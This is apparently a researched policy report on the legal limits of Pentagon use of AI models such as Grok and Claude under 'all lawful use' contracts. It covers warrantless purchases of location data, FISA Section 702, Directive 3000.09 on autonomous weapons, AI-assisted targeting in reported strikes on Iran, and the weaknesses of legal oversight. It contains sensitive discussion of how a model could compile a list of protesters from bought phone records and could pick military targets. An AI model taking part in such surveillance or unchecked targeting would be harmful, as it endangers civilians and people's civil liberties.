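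Government agencies do not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for the "purchase or use of commercially available data for intelligence purposes" (quoted in *End-Running Warrants*). Legal scholar Orin Kerr's *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment* (2021) also concludes that the government may buy location data without a warrant. The basic argument is that the Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and buying something on the open market, such as a newspaper, isn't normally a search.

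Rahbar (2022) argues in *Laundering Data* that the purchases violate *Carpenter*. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology compares them to police paying a landlord for the key to a tenant's home instead of going to a judge. Hardly anyone who installs a flashlight app expects it to sell records of their movements. The comparison would be weaker if phone owners had knowingly agreed to such sales.

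*Chatrie* strengthened the critics' case. The Court rejected the idea that people who use their phones in ordinary ways are sharing private information "which then can be freely passed on to the government". Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that after this ruling it would make little sense for Fourth Amendment protection to depend on whether the government paid for the data. They expect the government to turn to other arguments. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, has claimed that the Fourth Amendment is no obstacle when the records carry an advertising ID instead of a phone number. That argument is weak because the address where a phone spends every night can help identify its owner.

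The critics are probably right about location data, but winning in court might help them less than they hope. The usual warrant requirement applies to searches for evidence of a crime, so if a military agency bought the data for foreign intelligence, a court could call the purchase a search and still find it reasonable without a warrant. In addition, *Chatrie* covers only phone locations. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, asked whether the police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Venmo payments, and the majority didn't answer.

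### What the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act covers

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) governs wiretapping and similar surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the government normally has to show a special court there is probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. The government couldn't show that about the population of a whole state, which is the main reason "all lawful use" doesn't let the military listen to everyone's calls.

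Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed the need for individual court orders when the target is a foreigner abroad. Instead, the court approves general procedures for up to a year, and the agencies pick the targets. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of about 350,000 targets in 2025. When an American emails a target, the government gets that email too, and agencies can later search the collected data for that American's messages without a warrant. The Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA) is one of the agencies that work with this data.

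Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The court had approved another year of it in March, and a transition rule keeps existing orders in force until they expire. The Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, calculates that they will expire on March 17, 2027. If Congress does nothing, the government will then generally need a separate court order for each target.

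FISA places few limits on buying records from data brokers, because such purchases aren't normally "electronic surveillance" as the law defines it. According to *End-Running Warrants*, buying the records without a warrant doesn't violate other existing statutes either.

### The president's order and the Pentagon's manual

Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, sets general rules for the intelligence agencies, including for much of the surveillance abroad that FISA doesn't cover. It allows agencies to collect, keep and share information about "US persons" (mainly citizens and permanent residents) only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. A president can change the order without asking Congress.

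The Pentagon's procedures are in a 2016 manual, DoDM 5240.01, which the NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022) reprints for its own staff. An intelligence unit may deliberately collect information about Americans only if it reasonably believes it needs the information for an authorized mission. The information must also fit one of several categories.

One category is publicly available information, which under the manual includes information that the public can buy. The manual also classes public sources as among the least intrusive and generally gives them preference. That preference makes sense for a newspaper subscription but much less sense for a record of everywhere a person slept last year.

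The 2016 manual does contain protections. Under the previous version, the military "collected" information only when it officially accepted the information for use, so a unit could hold a large database and say it hadn't collected anything (Department of Defense, 2016). The 2016 manual counts information as collected on receipt, so its protections would apply to a million phones' records from the day they arrived. If the volume or sensitivity of the data raises special concerns, the head of the agency or a delegate must decide whether to approve the collection. Intelligence units also may not collect or keep information about Americans solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as peaceful protest.

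The limits on analysis are looser. Analysts don't need a judge's permission to search stored data for information about Americans, but they need a reason connected to their mission and must tailor the search, as far as practicable, to avoid returning irrelevant information about Americans. This works reasonably well when an analyst searches for one suspect's name. But if the mission is to find an unknown spy among a million people, the agency could argue that having a model profile all of them is as narrow as the search can practicably be.

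At least one court has been stricter about data the government already holds. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, released in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that the government generally needs a warrant to look for an American's communications among the messages it has collected under Section 702. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned the contents of messages, not purchased location records.

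Separate rules limit the military's help to the police. The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it, and Congress has allowed it in some cases, such as insurrections. Soldiers generally may not take a direct part in police searches or arrests. But another statute lets the military give the police relevant information it picked up during its normal operations.

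### A million phones and one protest

Suppose several thousand people protest outside an Army base. A military intelligence agency buys a month of location records on a million phones in the region and asks a model to list everyone who attended.

The agency begins by buying the records, for which it needs an authorized mission. Protecting the base from a foreign-backed attack might qualify, but curiosity about the president's critics would not. A senior official would probably have to approve such a large collection. The law is unsettled on whether the agency also needs a warrant, because that depends on whether *Carpenter* applies to purchased records. Anthropic's exclusion would not have affected this step, since the agency can buy data without using Claude.

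Next, the agency asks the model which phones were near the protest. No statute clearly requires a warrant to analyze records that the agency has bought. The manual's rule on protests applies only if monitoring the protest is the agency's sole purpose, and the agency would say it was also protecting the base. Critics could reply that querying the records is itself a search. In *Chatrie*, the Court worried about this ability to choose a place and find out who had been there.

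Anthropic's exclusion of mass surveillance could have helped here, because the company could have objected without showing that the search was illegal. The Pentagon might have answered that picking out a few thousand people at one event isn't "mass" surveillance. Anthropic would probably have had the better argument, since the model has to go through a million people's movements to find them. But without a clear definition in the contract, the company could have lost.

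The model then has to match the phones to names. In *Chatrie*, the police got the names from Google. Here the model could compare each phone's overnight location with property records, without any company's help. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it has exceptions for records that a statute authorizes and for authorized law enforcement work. The agency might claim one of these exceptions, and the protesters' lawyers would dispute it. A list of named protesters is the output that Anthropic could most easily have called mass surveillance of Americans.

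Finally, the agency might send the list to the local police. The Posse Comitatus Act probably wouldn't stop it from sharing evidence of crimes if it had made the list for its own mission, but the legal risk would be greater if the police had asked the military to compile it. Anthropic's exclusion covered the use of Claude, so it would have applied to making the list with the model, but not to sharing the list afterward.

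All of this assumes that Anthropic found out, although it couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. xAI might not find out about such a list either. Under the terms it reportedly accepted, it would also need to show that the agency had broken the law, and much of that law is unsettled.

### Is existing law enough?

The Pentagon says it has no plans for mass surveillance, and by OpenAI's account the department considers such surveillance of Americans illegal anyway.

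An agency that wanted a list of protesters would have to get around the manual and the Privacy Act, and might also violate the First and Fourth Amendments. The Defense Intelligence Agency's five investigations in two and a half years don't amount to mass surveillance. Internal rules can also change what agencies do. The FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although Congress never required a warrant for them.

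But the assurance depends on how the Pentagon defines mass surveillance, and it hasn't published a definition. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought it could legally search data on Americans' movements without a warrant. If the Pentagon thinks the same about searching the million phones, it could sincerely call mass surveillance illegal and still run the search.

The Supreme Court's reasoning about location data gives some support to Anthropic's argument that the law hasn't kept up with AI. In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the Court pointed out that following someone for a long time used to be difficult and expensive, so the police rarely did it. Location databases removed most of that difficulty and expense, and language models remove much of the rest.

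In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. That danger is much worse than one list of protesters. Amodei wanted some uses to be off limits in democracies even if they turned out to be legal, so the essay's argument doesn't depend on how courts interpret *Carpenter*.

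Critics also doubt that courts can enforce the law here. Laperruque and Ringrose point out that agencies buy data in secret, so the people in a database rarely learn enough to sue. Even a successful case can take years. The police got the warrant in *Chatrie* in 2019, and the courts still haven't decided whether it was valid. Protesters who sue also face the precedent of *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), in which the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to the Army's surveillance of civilian protests because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that it had caused them any specific harm.

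### Bills that would close the gap

Congress could settle the question about purchases much faster than the courts. Don Bell, a lawyer at The Constitution Project, told CyberScoop after *Chatrie* that Congress still needed to ban warrantless purchases of data. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which twenty senators introduced in an earlier Congress, was meant to do that. In July 2026, Laperruque and Ringrose were still urging Congress to pass it. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a newer bipartisan bill, would also require warrants for such purchases. Congress had not enacted it when Section 702 expired.

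Other bills deal mainly with Section 702. According to the Congressional Research Service, H.R. 8035 would extend the section unchanged. S. 3893 would require a warrant to search the collected messages for those of an American. That would protect an American who had emailed a foreign target, but a warrant rule limited to Section 702 data wouldn't affect an agency that bought a million phone records from a broker.

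The fight over renewal has moved to the annual defense bill. In November, the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore Section 702 and warned that delay would put lives at risk. Two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, want to renew it before the new Congress takes office, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expects that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the program, so waiting might produce a stricter law.

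More than 25 civil society groups oppose adding the renewal of Section 702 to the defense bill. They want warrants for searches of Americans' messages and an end to warrantless data purchases. As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include Section 702.

If Congress did ban the purchases, the ban would apply to the Pentagon whichever AI model it used. xAI wouldn't have to renegotiate its contract, because buying the million phone records without a warrant would no longer be lawful.

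## What does the law require when AI helps to use force?

"All lawful use" lets the military use a model to help pick targets, and probably lets it give a model control of a weapon. No treaty or US statute bans fully autonomous weapons outright. The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, but it mostly governs what the military may attack and how much harm it may do to civilians, not whether a person or a machine picks the target. The most specific rules on human involvement are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a policy it can rewrite or waive.

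### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called the law of war, comes from treaties such as the Geneva Conventions and from custom, meaning practices that countries accept as binding. The United States never ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out the rules for attacks in most detail, but it accepts the basic rules. Pentagon policy requires US forces to follow this law, so a contract for "all lawful use" presumably doesn't allow uses that break it.

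Suppose the Air Force officer who asked Grok to rank ten rocket launchers must decide whether to strike one that is parked beside an apartment building. The rule of distinction allows attacks on fighters and military objects but not on civilians or their property, so the officer may aim at the launcher but not at the building. The rule of proportionality forbids the strike if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If the building is full of families and the launcher is broken, the strike is probably illegal. The rule of precautions requires the officer to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, such as using a smaller bomb or waiting for the launcher to move.

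Grok could help with all of this, for example by estimating how many people live in the building, but the legal duties stay with people. A Defense official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command".

Precautions are especially important when a model uses old information. US forces struck an Iranian girls' school early in the war, and according to NOTUS, outdated data had reportedly labeled it a military facility. Nobody has established that a model played any part in that mistake, but a model using the same data could easily have repeated it, and the officers would still have had a duty to check.

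None of these rules explicitly requires a person to approve each attack, but some critics think they require it in practice. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) argue that automating lethal targeting without enough human oversight "may violate the laws of war".

Whether using a weapon is legal depends largely on the weapon and where the military uses it. Since the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In a desert with no civilian radar nearby, a machine can follow the rule of distinction fairly easily. Telling fighters from civilians in a crowded market is much harder, and using a weapon there that couldn't do it would be illegal.

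Government lawyers also review new weapons before the military uses them. They assess the weapon in general, such as whether soldiers can aim it at a military target, rather than each future strike. Directive 3000.09 requires this review when the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Grok isn't a weapon when it summarizes reports, so putting it on a classified network wouldn't by itself trigger a weapons review.

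Countries have discussed special rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The United Nations wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous ones by 2026, but Just Security reported that as of July, countries still disagreed even about how to define them.

### How Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons

The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that can do this counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it.

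A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model.

Just Security gives an example the definition doesn't settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected or are choosing targets themselves.

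The classification also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. The defense company Anduril makes Altius drones that can carry out an entire mission alone, but their operators reportedly make the final decision on each attack. The directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous if the military intends to use its autonomous mode.

The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that aren't weapons. The exclusion of cyber weapons could matter for language models, since writing and running code is one of the things they do best.

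### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

Under the directive, the Pentagon must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, US diplomats said the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation.

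That is a reasonable argument for some weapons. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so the appropriate way to exercise judgment may be to decide in advance when to turn on the ship's defenses. But the same flexibility makes it hard to show that the Pentagon has broken the rule. A commander who sends a drone to destroy any launcher it finds in a valley has also exercised judgment, by choosing the valley, the drone and the time.

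A Defense official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase usually means that a person approves each attack, which the directive doesn't require. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the earlier version by the Washington think tank CSIS, explained that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 version doesn't contain the phrase either. The official may have been describing military practice, which could be stricter than the policy.

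In September 2025, 42 other countries called for a different standard for these weapons, "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. That phrase is vague too, but "control" suggests that a person can still affect what the weapon does after launch, while a commander could exercise "judgment" entirely beforehand.

The difference between human judgment and human control matters for OpenAI's contract, which bars its model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". If the directive requires only human judgment, the Pentagon could argue that the directive never triggers this restriction. OpenAI could answer that both sides must have had the directive in mind, since it is the department's main policy on the subject and the contract cites it. Under a bare "all lawful use" clause, xAI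 would have no such restriction to argue from.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding. The current under secretary for research and engineering is Emil Michael, who led the talks with Anthropic.

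Before development, the officials must confirm that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that it accounts for risks to people who aren't targets. They also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need a completed legal review and test results.

Tests must show that the military can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. This could be difficult for a weapon that relies on a language model. If the problem came from Grok's training, a fix might require a new version of the model.

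The directive also exempts several groups of weapons from senior review. The table applies its rules to some simple examples.

| Weapon | Classification | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that strikes one launcher an officer selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A ship's guns that shoot down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Autonomous, but defends a crewed ship against objects | No |
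| A jammer that finds and disrupts enemy radios by itself | Autonomous, but causes no physical damage | No |
| A drone that searches a valley and strikes any launcher it finds | Autonomous | Yes |
| The same drone, with an operator who can call off an attack | Autonomous, with supervision | Yes |
| Malware that chooses which enemy computers to disable | Cyber weapon, outside the directive | No |

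The exemption for defensive weapons partly covers Michael's hypothetical about hypersonic missiles. A supervised system that protected a staffed military base from an incoming missile wouldn't need senior review. It is less clear whether a system protecting the whole country would qualify. Michael had told Amodei that the Pentagon didn't distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons, but the directive does distinguish between them in deciding which systems need senior review.

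The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver doesn't remove the general requirement for human judgment, and waiving Pentagon policy doesn't make an illegal attack legal.

It is hard to tell how much the review restricts the military in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials have since declined to discuss which weapons go through it. If no weapon has had to go through the review, the military may have been cautious about building such weapons, or it may have found ways to avoid the process.

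### Has the Pentagon changed the directive?

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive, which the Pentagon had last updated in 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to issue it and required annual reviews afterward. It is unclear whether he met the deadline. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules, but it may be out of date.

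Trump's memo could lead to either looser or stricter rules. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for how their forces use them. The memo is clearer about suppliers. It requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. An agreement that let xAI block Grok's use in a weapon would conflict with that policy.

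Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned that a rushed update to the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations. The question is important because the existing directive may not cover such recommendations.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. That interest in reliability is a good reason to expect caution about friendly fire, since no commander wants a drone that attacks its own side. It is a weaker reason to expect caution about foreign civilians, who have no say in what the Pentagon buys.

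The update could soon affect many more weapons. In October, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported on December 2, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that an internal memo had set deadlines for the plan.

Congress may put some of the directive into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons and intervene, and the weapons would have to record how they selected targets. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

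The Senate draft would not ban autonomous weapons, and it largely endorses the Pentagon's plans for them. Like the directive, it doesn't specify how much human judgment is enough. Still, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only "non-statutory requirements", so it couldn't waive these rules if they became law. The Arms Control Association reported that the House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Negotiators were still working on the bill in November.

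### Summarizing intelligence, proposing targets and directing weapons

The debate over military AI often treats very different uses as the same. Three ways the officer with the rocket launchers could use Grok illustrate the differences.

Suppose Grok reads a thousand intercepted messages and reports that a rocket unit has moved into a village. Grok isn't acting as a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply, and Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons wouldn't have prevented Claude from doing the same. But if Grok leaves out a message about families sheltering in the village, an officer may approve a strike without knowing they are there, and the strike could kill them.

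Next, Grok proposes the launchers in the village as targets, and the officer decides whether to attack each one. If Grok is part of a weapon, the directive probably classifies that weapon as semi-autonomous, because it allows weapons in that category to suggest targets to an operator. If Grok works in separate planning software, the directive may not apply. Just Security notes that it is unclear how the directive covers AI that recommends plans to commanders. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the chain of software and people that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring Grok's planning role under the directive, but it could subject a lot of ordinary planning software to weapons rules.

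"All lawful use" permits this kind of targeting, as did Anthropic's terms, but the officer has to make a real decision. Toh and Ayoub warn that officers who are supposed to verify a model's targets may become too willing to accept them. An officer who approves the whole list without looking at it technically keeps a human involved but does little to meet the duty to verify targets.

Finally, Grok picks a launcher as its target and sends a drone to destroy it without asking the officer. This makes the weapon autonomous, so it needs senior review unless an exemption or waiver applies. The law of armed conflict doesn't forbid the attack just because Grok chose the target. Anthropic's terms would have excluded this use, but the terms xAI reportedly accepted would allow it if the weapon and the attack were legal.

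News reports on Claude and Grok in Iran mostly describe the models being used to help find and choose targets. Neither model is known to have launched an attack without a person's approval.

### What Stanley's statement shows about Grok in Iran

The best evidence that Grok has contributed to attacks is a June statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, in a pollution lawsuit over xAI's data center near Memphis. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued on April 14 over 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power the data center, Colossus 2. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) reported that the NAACP accused xAI of installing the turbines without the required air permits. The law firm Mitchell Williams (2026) identifies the case as No. 3:26-cv-00074 in the federal court for northern Mississippi.

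On June 15, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, calling Grok's availability "a matter of paramount national security" (Kanu, 2026, *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP*). In a statement supporting that request, Stanley argued that shutting down the turbines would endanger national security (Route Fifty, 2026, *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*).

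The government's own memo described Grok as one of three models that could support critical operations on secret and top-secret networks, according to Gizmodo's *Under Trump, DOJ Moves to Intervene in NAACP Lawsuit*. This weakens the idea that Grok was irreplaceable.

News outlets disagree about whether Stanley credited the strikes to Grok or to Maven Smart System, the targeting platform in which Grok is one component. They all quote him as saying that US forces had help using "over 2,000 munitions" on "2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP story carried by the Oman Observer, reports that he credited Maven, while Common Dreams attributes the result to Grok itself.

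The difference matters because Maven does much more than run a language model. It combines satellite images, drone video, phone locations and radar data, and includes other AI tools. If Stanley meant Maven, Grok might have helped with only some of the 2,000 targets, or only with drafting paperwork. But Air Force Times reported that he also called the example a testament to the "greatly increased operational efficiency" that Grok made possible, so he evidently wanted to give Grok some of the credit.

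The timing is another reason for caution. Air Force Times reports that the 96 hours fell in the first four days of combat, which began on February 28. News of xAI's agreement had come five days earlier, and according to the Mowshowitz newsletter, Claude was still the only model on classified networks after the war began.

Claude reportedly helped with 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the campaign, according to NOTUS. The Intercept cites a March report in the Wall Street Journal that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude for work including "target identification". The Pentagon could still use Claude despite the ban on Anthropic's technology because it had up to six months to stop.

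These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because both models could have been running in Maven at once. Still, Claude probably did more of the work than Grok in the opening days. Stanley's statement is strong evidence that the military was using Grok in Maven by June, but weaker evidence that Grok helped choose those first 2,000 targets.

### One target every three minutes

Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about 21 an hour, or one every three minutes. If the report about the first day is right, the pace that day was about 42 attacks an hour, or one every 86 seconds.

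Many people can review targets at the same time, so these averages don't mean that someone spent three minutes reviewing each one. Giving every target a full hour of one person's attention would have required 21 people on duty at all times, or about 63 working eight-hour shifts, which is a small staff for a military campaign of this size.

Some of the review may also have happened before the war. Military planners often study fixed targets, such as air bases and missile factories, months in advance. If they had already checked 1,500 of the targets, the staff would have needed to review only about five new ones an hour during those four days. Planners have much less time to review moving targets, such as rocket launchers.

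At that pace, a single commander could not have carefully reviewed every strike. Even without sleeping, that commander would have had less than three minutes for each strike to check the target and weigh the risk to civilians. The military must have divided the decisions among many people, relied heavily on earlier checks, or approved some targets with very little review.

A small error rate could do a lot of harm when forces strike many targets. If one target in a hundred was a mistake, US forces would have struck 20 wrong targets in four days.

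To judge whether the human review was adequate, an investigator would need to know how many people checked targets, how long they took and how often they rejected the targets Maven proposed. None of the coverage of Stanley's statement includes those figures. The Senate draft would require records of target selection, which could help in future wars, but only for systems that the law covers.

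## Who decides whether a use is lawful, and who checks?

The government's own lawyers decide first whether a use of Grok is lawful, and their decision usually stands. If xAI accepted "all lawful use", those lawyers also decide in practice what xAI's contract allows. Congress, inspectors general, courts and journalists can challenge the decision, but they first have to find out how Grok was used on a classified network.

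### Who gives the first legal opinion?

If a military intelligence agency had bought location records on a million phones and wanted a model to list everyone at a protest, an analyst with doubts about this would normally ask the agency's lawyers. In a combat unit, a similar question would go to a judge advocate, a uniformed lawyer who advises the commander. Hard or politically sensitive questions can move up to the Pentagon's general counsel, a civilian nominated by the president, whose view prevails over those of the department's other lawyers.

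The Office of Legal Counsel, a small part of the Justice Department that advises the whole executive branch, is above them all. Agencies treat its opinions as binding, but it generally gives one only when asked, so a general counsel who feels sure of the law on the phone records can decide without consulting it.

Lawyers usually approve a type of activity, such as searching purchased data for threats to a base. They don't review every prompt, so analysts judge whether a particular request fits. An analyst using a model could run hundreds of searches under one approval.

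The public rarely sees this legal advice. The Office of Legal Counsel publishes only the opinions it chooses to, and the Pentagon can usually keep its lawyers' advice confidential. In 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington let the government withhold one of the office's opinions, on how the FBI could get phone records without a court order. Outsiders would have no way of knowing if the Pentagon already has a written opinion on whether it can lawfully use a model to profile a million phone owners.

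### What happens when a lawyer objects

A judge advocate, or military lawyer, advises on whether a use is lawful, and the commander decides. Federal law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with judge advocates' independent legal advice, but it doesn't require commanders to follow it. A lawyer whose advice is rejected can go to a more senior lawyer or an inspector general. Service members must refuse a clearly illegal order, but refusing is risky when the law is unsettled, as it is on purchased data, because a court-martial might decide that the order was legal.

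Senior lawyers can also side with the commander. In November 2025, NBC News reported that the top lawyer at US Southern Command had doubted the legality of military strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. More senior officials, including some at the Office of Legal Counsel, reportedly overruled the lawyer. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew about the operations had raised such concerns. Senior officials could likewise overrule a lawyer who objected to one of Grok's uses, though the report did not concern Grok.

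In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and asked for nominations for their posts and the equivalent Navy post. He said he wanted lawyers who would give sound constitutional advice and not act as "roadblocks". It's reasonable to want lawyers who look for a legal way to do what a commander needs, but the removals also give the new lawyers a reason to withhold objections, and outsiders can't tell when they do.

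Hegseth didn't abolish the posts, and the law on independent advice still protects whoever holds them. Congress may also require the Pentagon to explain why it removes very senior officers. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Representative Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat, won an amendment to the annual defense bill that would give the Pentagon five days to do so, though Congress couldn't reverse the decision. The amendment would cover three-star generals, the rank of both lawyers Hegseth removed in 2025.

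### Could xAI dispute the Pentagon's answer?

The "all lawful use" terms do not make the Pentagon the final judge of what is lawful. If xAI thought the protest list was illegal, it could argue that the agency had broken the contract, and a court wouldn't have to accept the Pentagon's reading. Until a court ruled, the agency would keep using Grok on its own lawyers' advice.

In an ordinary federal contract, a supplier takes its complaint to the government's contracting officer, then to an appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims. It usually has to keep supplying the product while it waits for a decision. An "other transaction", which the Pentagon used for Anthropic's 2025 award, generally falls outside that system, so the two sides can write their own procedure. They could, for example, send disputes to a panel with security clearances, or suspend a contested use until the panel decides.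 It is not public whether xAI's classified agreement has a disputes procedure.

Google's reported terms show why the procedure matters. Google can't veto "lawful" operational decisions. If the Pentagon decides which decisions are lawful and the contract has no quick way to contest that, Google couldn't promptly block an unlawful one, even though the wording seems to allow it. Google would have to find out about the decision and sue, probably long after the operation was over.

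### The Pentagon's internal checks

The Pentagon's inspector general can read classified records, question staff and investigate complaints, so an analyst who objected to the protest list could complain to that office. The inspector general reports to both the defense secretary and Congress but can't order anyone to stop. The secretary can block an investigation to protect national security, but Congress must then be notified.

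Toh and Ayoub describe an earlier case in which the inspector general found a serious problem with military technology, but only after the program had run for years. In 2021, the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented reality headsets. A 2022 audit found that officials had not defined basic measures for testing whether soldiers would be comfortable using the headsets. In 2023, a congressman revealed that most soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. By then the program had cost about $1.5 billion.

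President Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025, citing "changing priorities". A federal judge later ruled that the firings were illegal but declined to reinstate anyone. The Pentagon inspector general's office kept the same legal powers under new leadership.

Hegseth made a deeper cut to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees weapons testing. In May 2025 he halved its staff and ended its contractor support. His order left 46 people, who oversee 268 weapons systems by Toh and Ayoub's count, or about six each. Hegseth said a review had found duplicated and nonessential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work may well have been redundant, since the military services run their own tests. But Congress created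 a separate office because the services also want their programs to succeed.

As an example of what testing can reveal, Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that image recognition software developed under Project Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in nearly perfect conditions and 30 percent in snow. Soldiers were correct 84 percent of the time. The software was an older kind of AI than Grok, and newer systems are probably better, but a buyer would want to know about a result like the one in snow before a war. The testing office oversees major weapons systems, so it may have had no role in testing a language model like Grok.

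Its staffing doesn't seem to have recovered. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The administration has also cut back the Pentagon's work on preventing and investigating civilian casualties, which Hegseth has treated as a distraction from making the military more lethal. Toh and Ayoub also point to an older problem, that the department's procedure for investigating civilian harm in combat doesn't address AI's role in decisions. After a strike that harms civilians, investigators could interview the officer who approved the target without asking why a model had suggested it.

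### What Congress can find out

Congress has the best outside access to classified information. The law requires the executive branch to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, including illegal ones. Committees can hold closed hearings, subpoena documents and withhold funding. Since 2025, the Pentagon has also had to notify the defense committees, with reasons, when it waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

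Last year's defense act requires a standard way of assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The act also created a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to set policy on the risks of advanced AI. Both could improve the department's decisions, but neither lets outsiders overrule them.

Toh and Ayoub argue that Congress has little incentive to challenge the executive branch on military operations and often lacks the expertise. Members of the minority party generally can't issue subpoenas. Most public questions about Grok have come from Democrats in letters that the Pentagon could ignore. After the midterm elections, an incoming Democratic majority could turn some of those questions into subpoenas.

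### Who vetted Grok?

Doubts about testing go back to the July 2025 award. DefenseScoop reports in *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that it asked the Pentagon what the department had done to check the four companies' models before awarding the contracts. An official replied that the department would assess the models' risks during the prototype work and was using "risk management practices", but would not answer follow-up questions.

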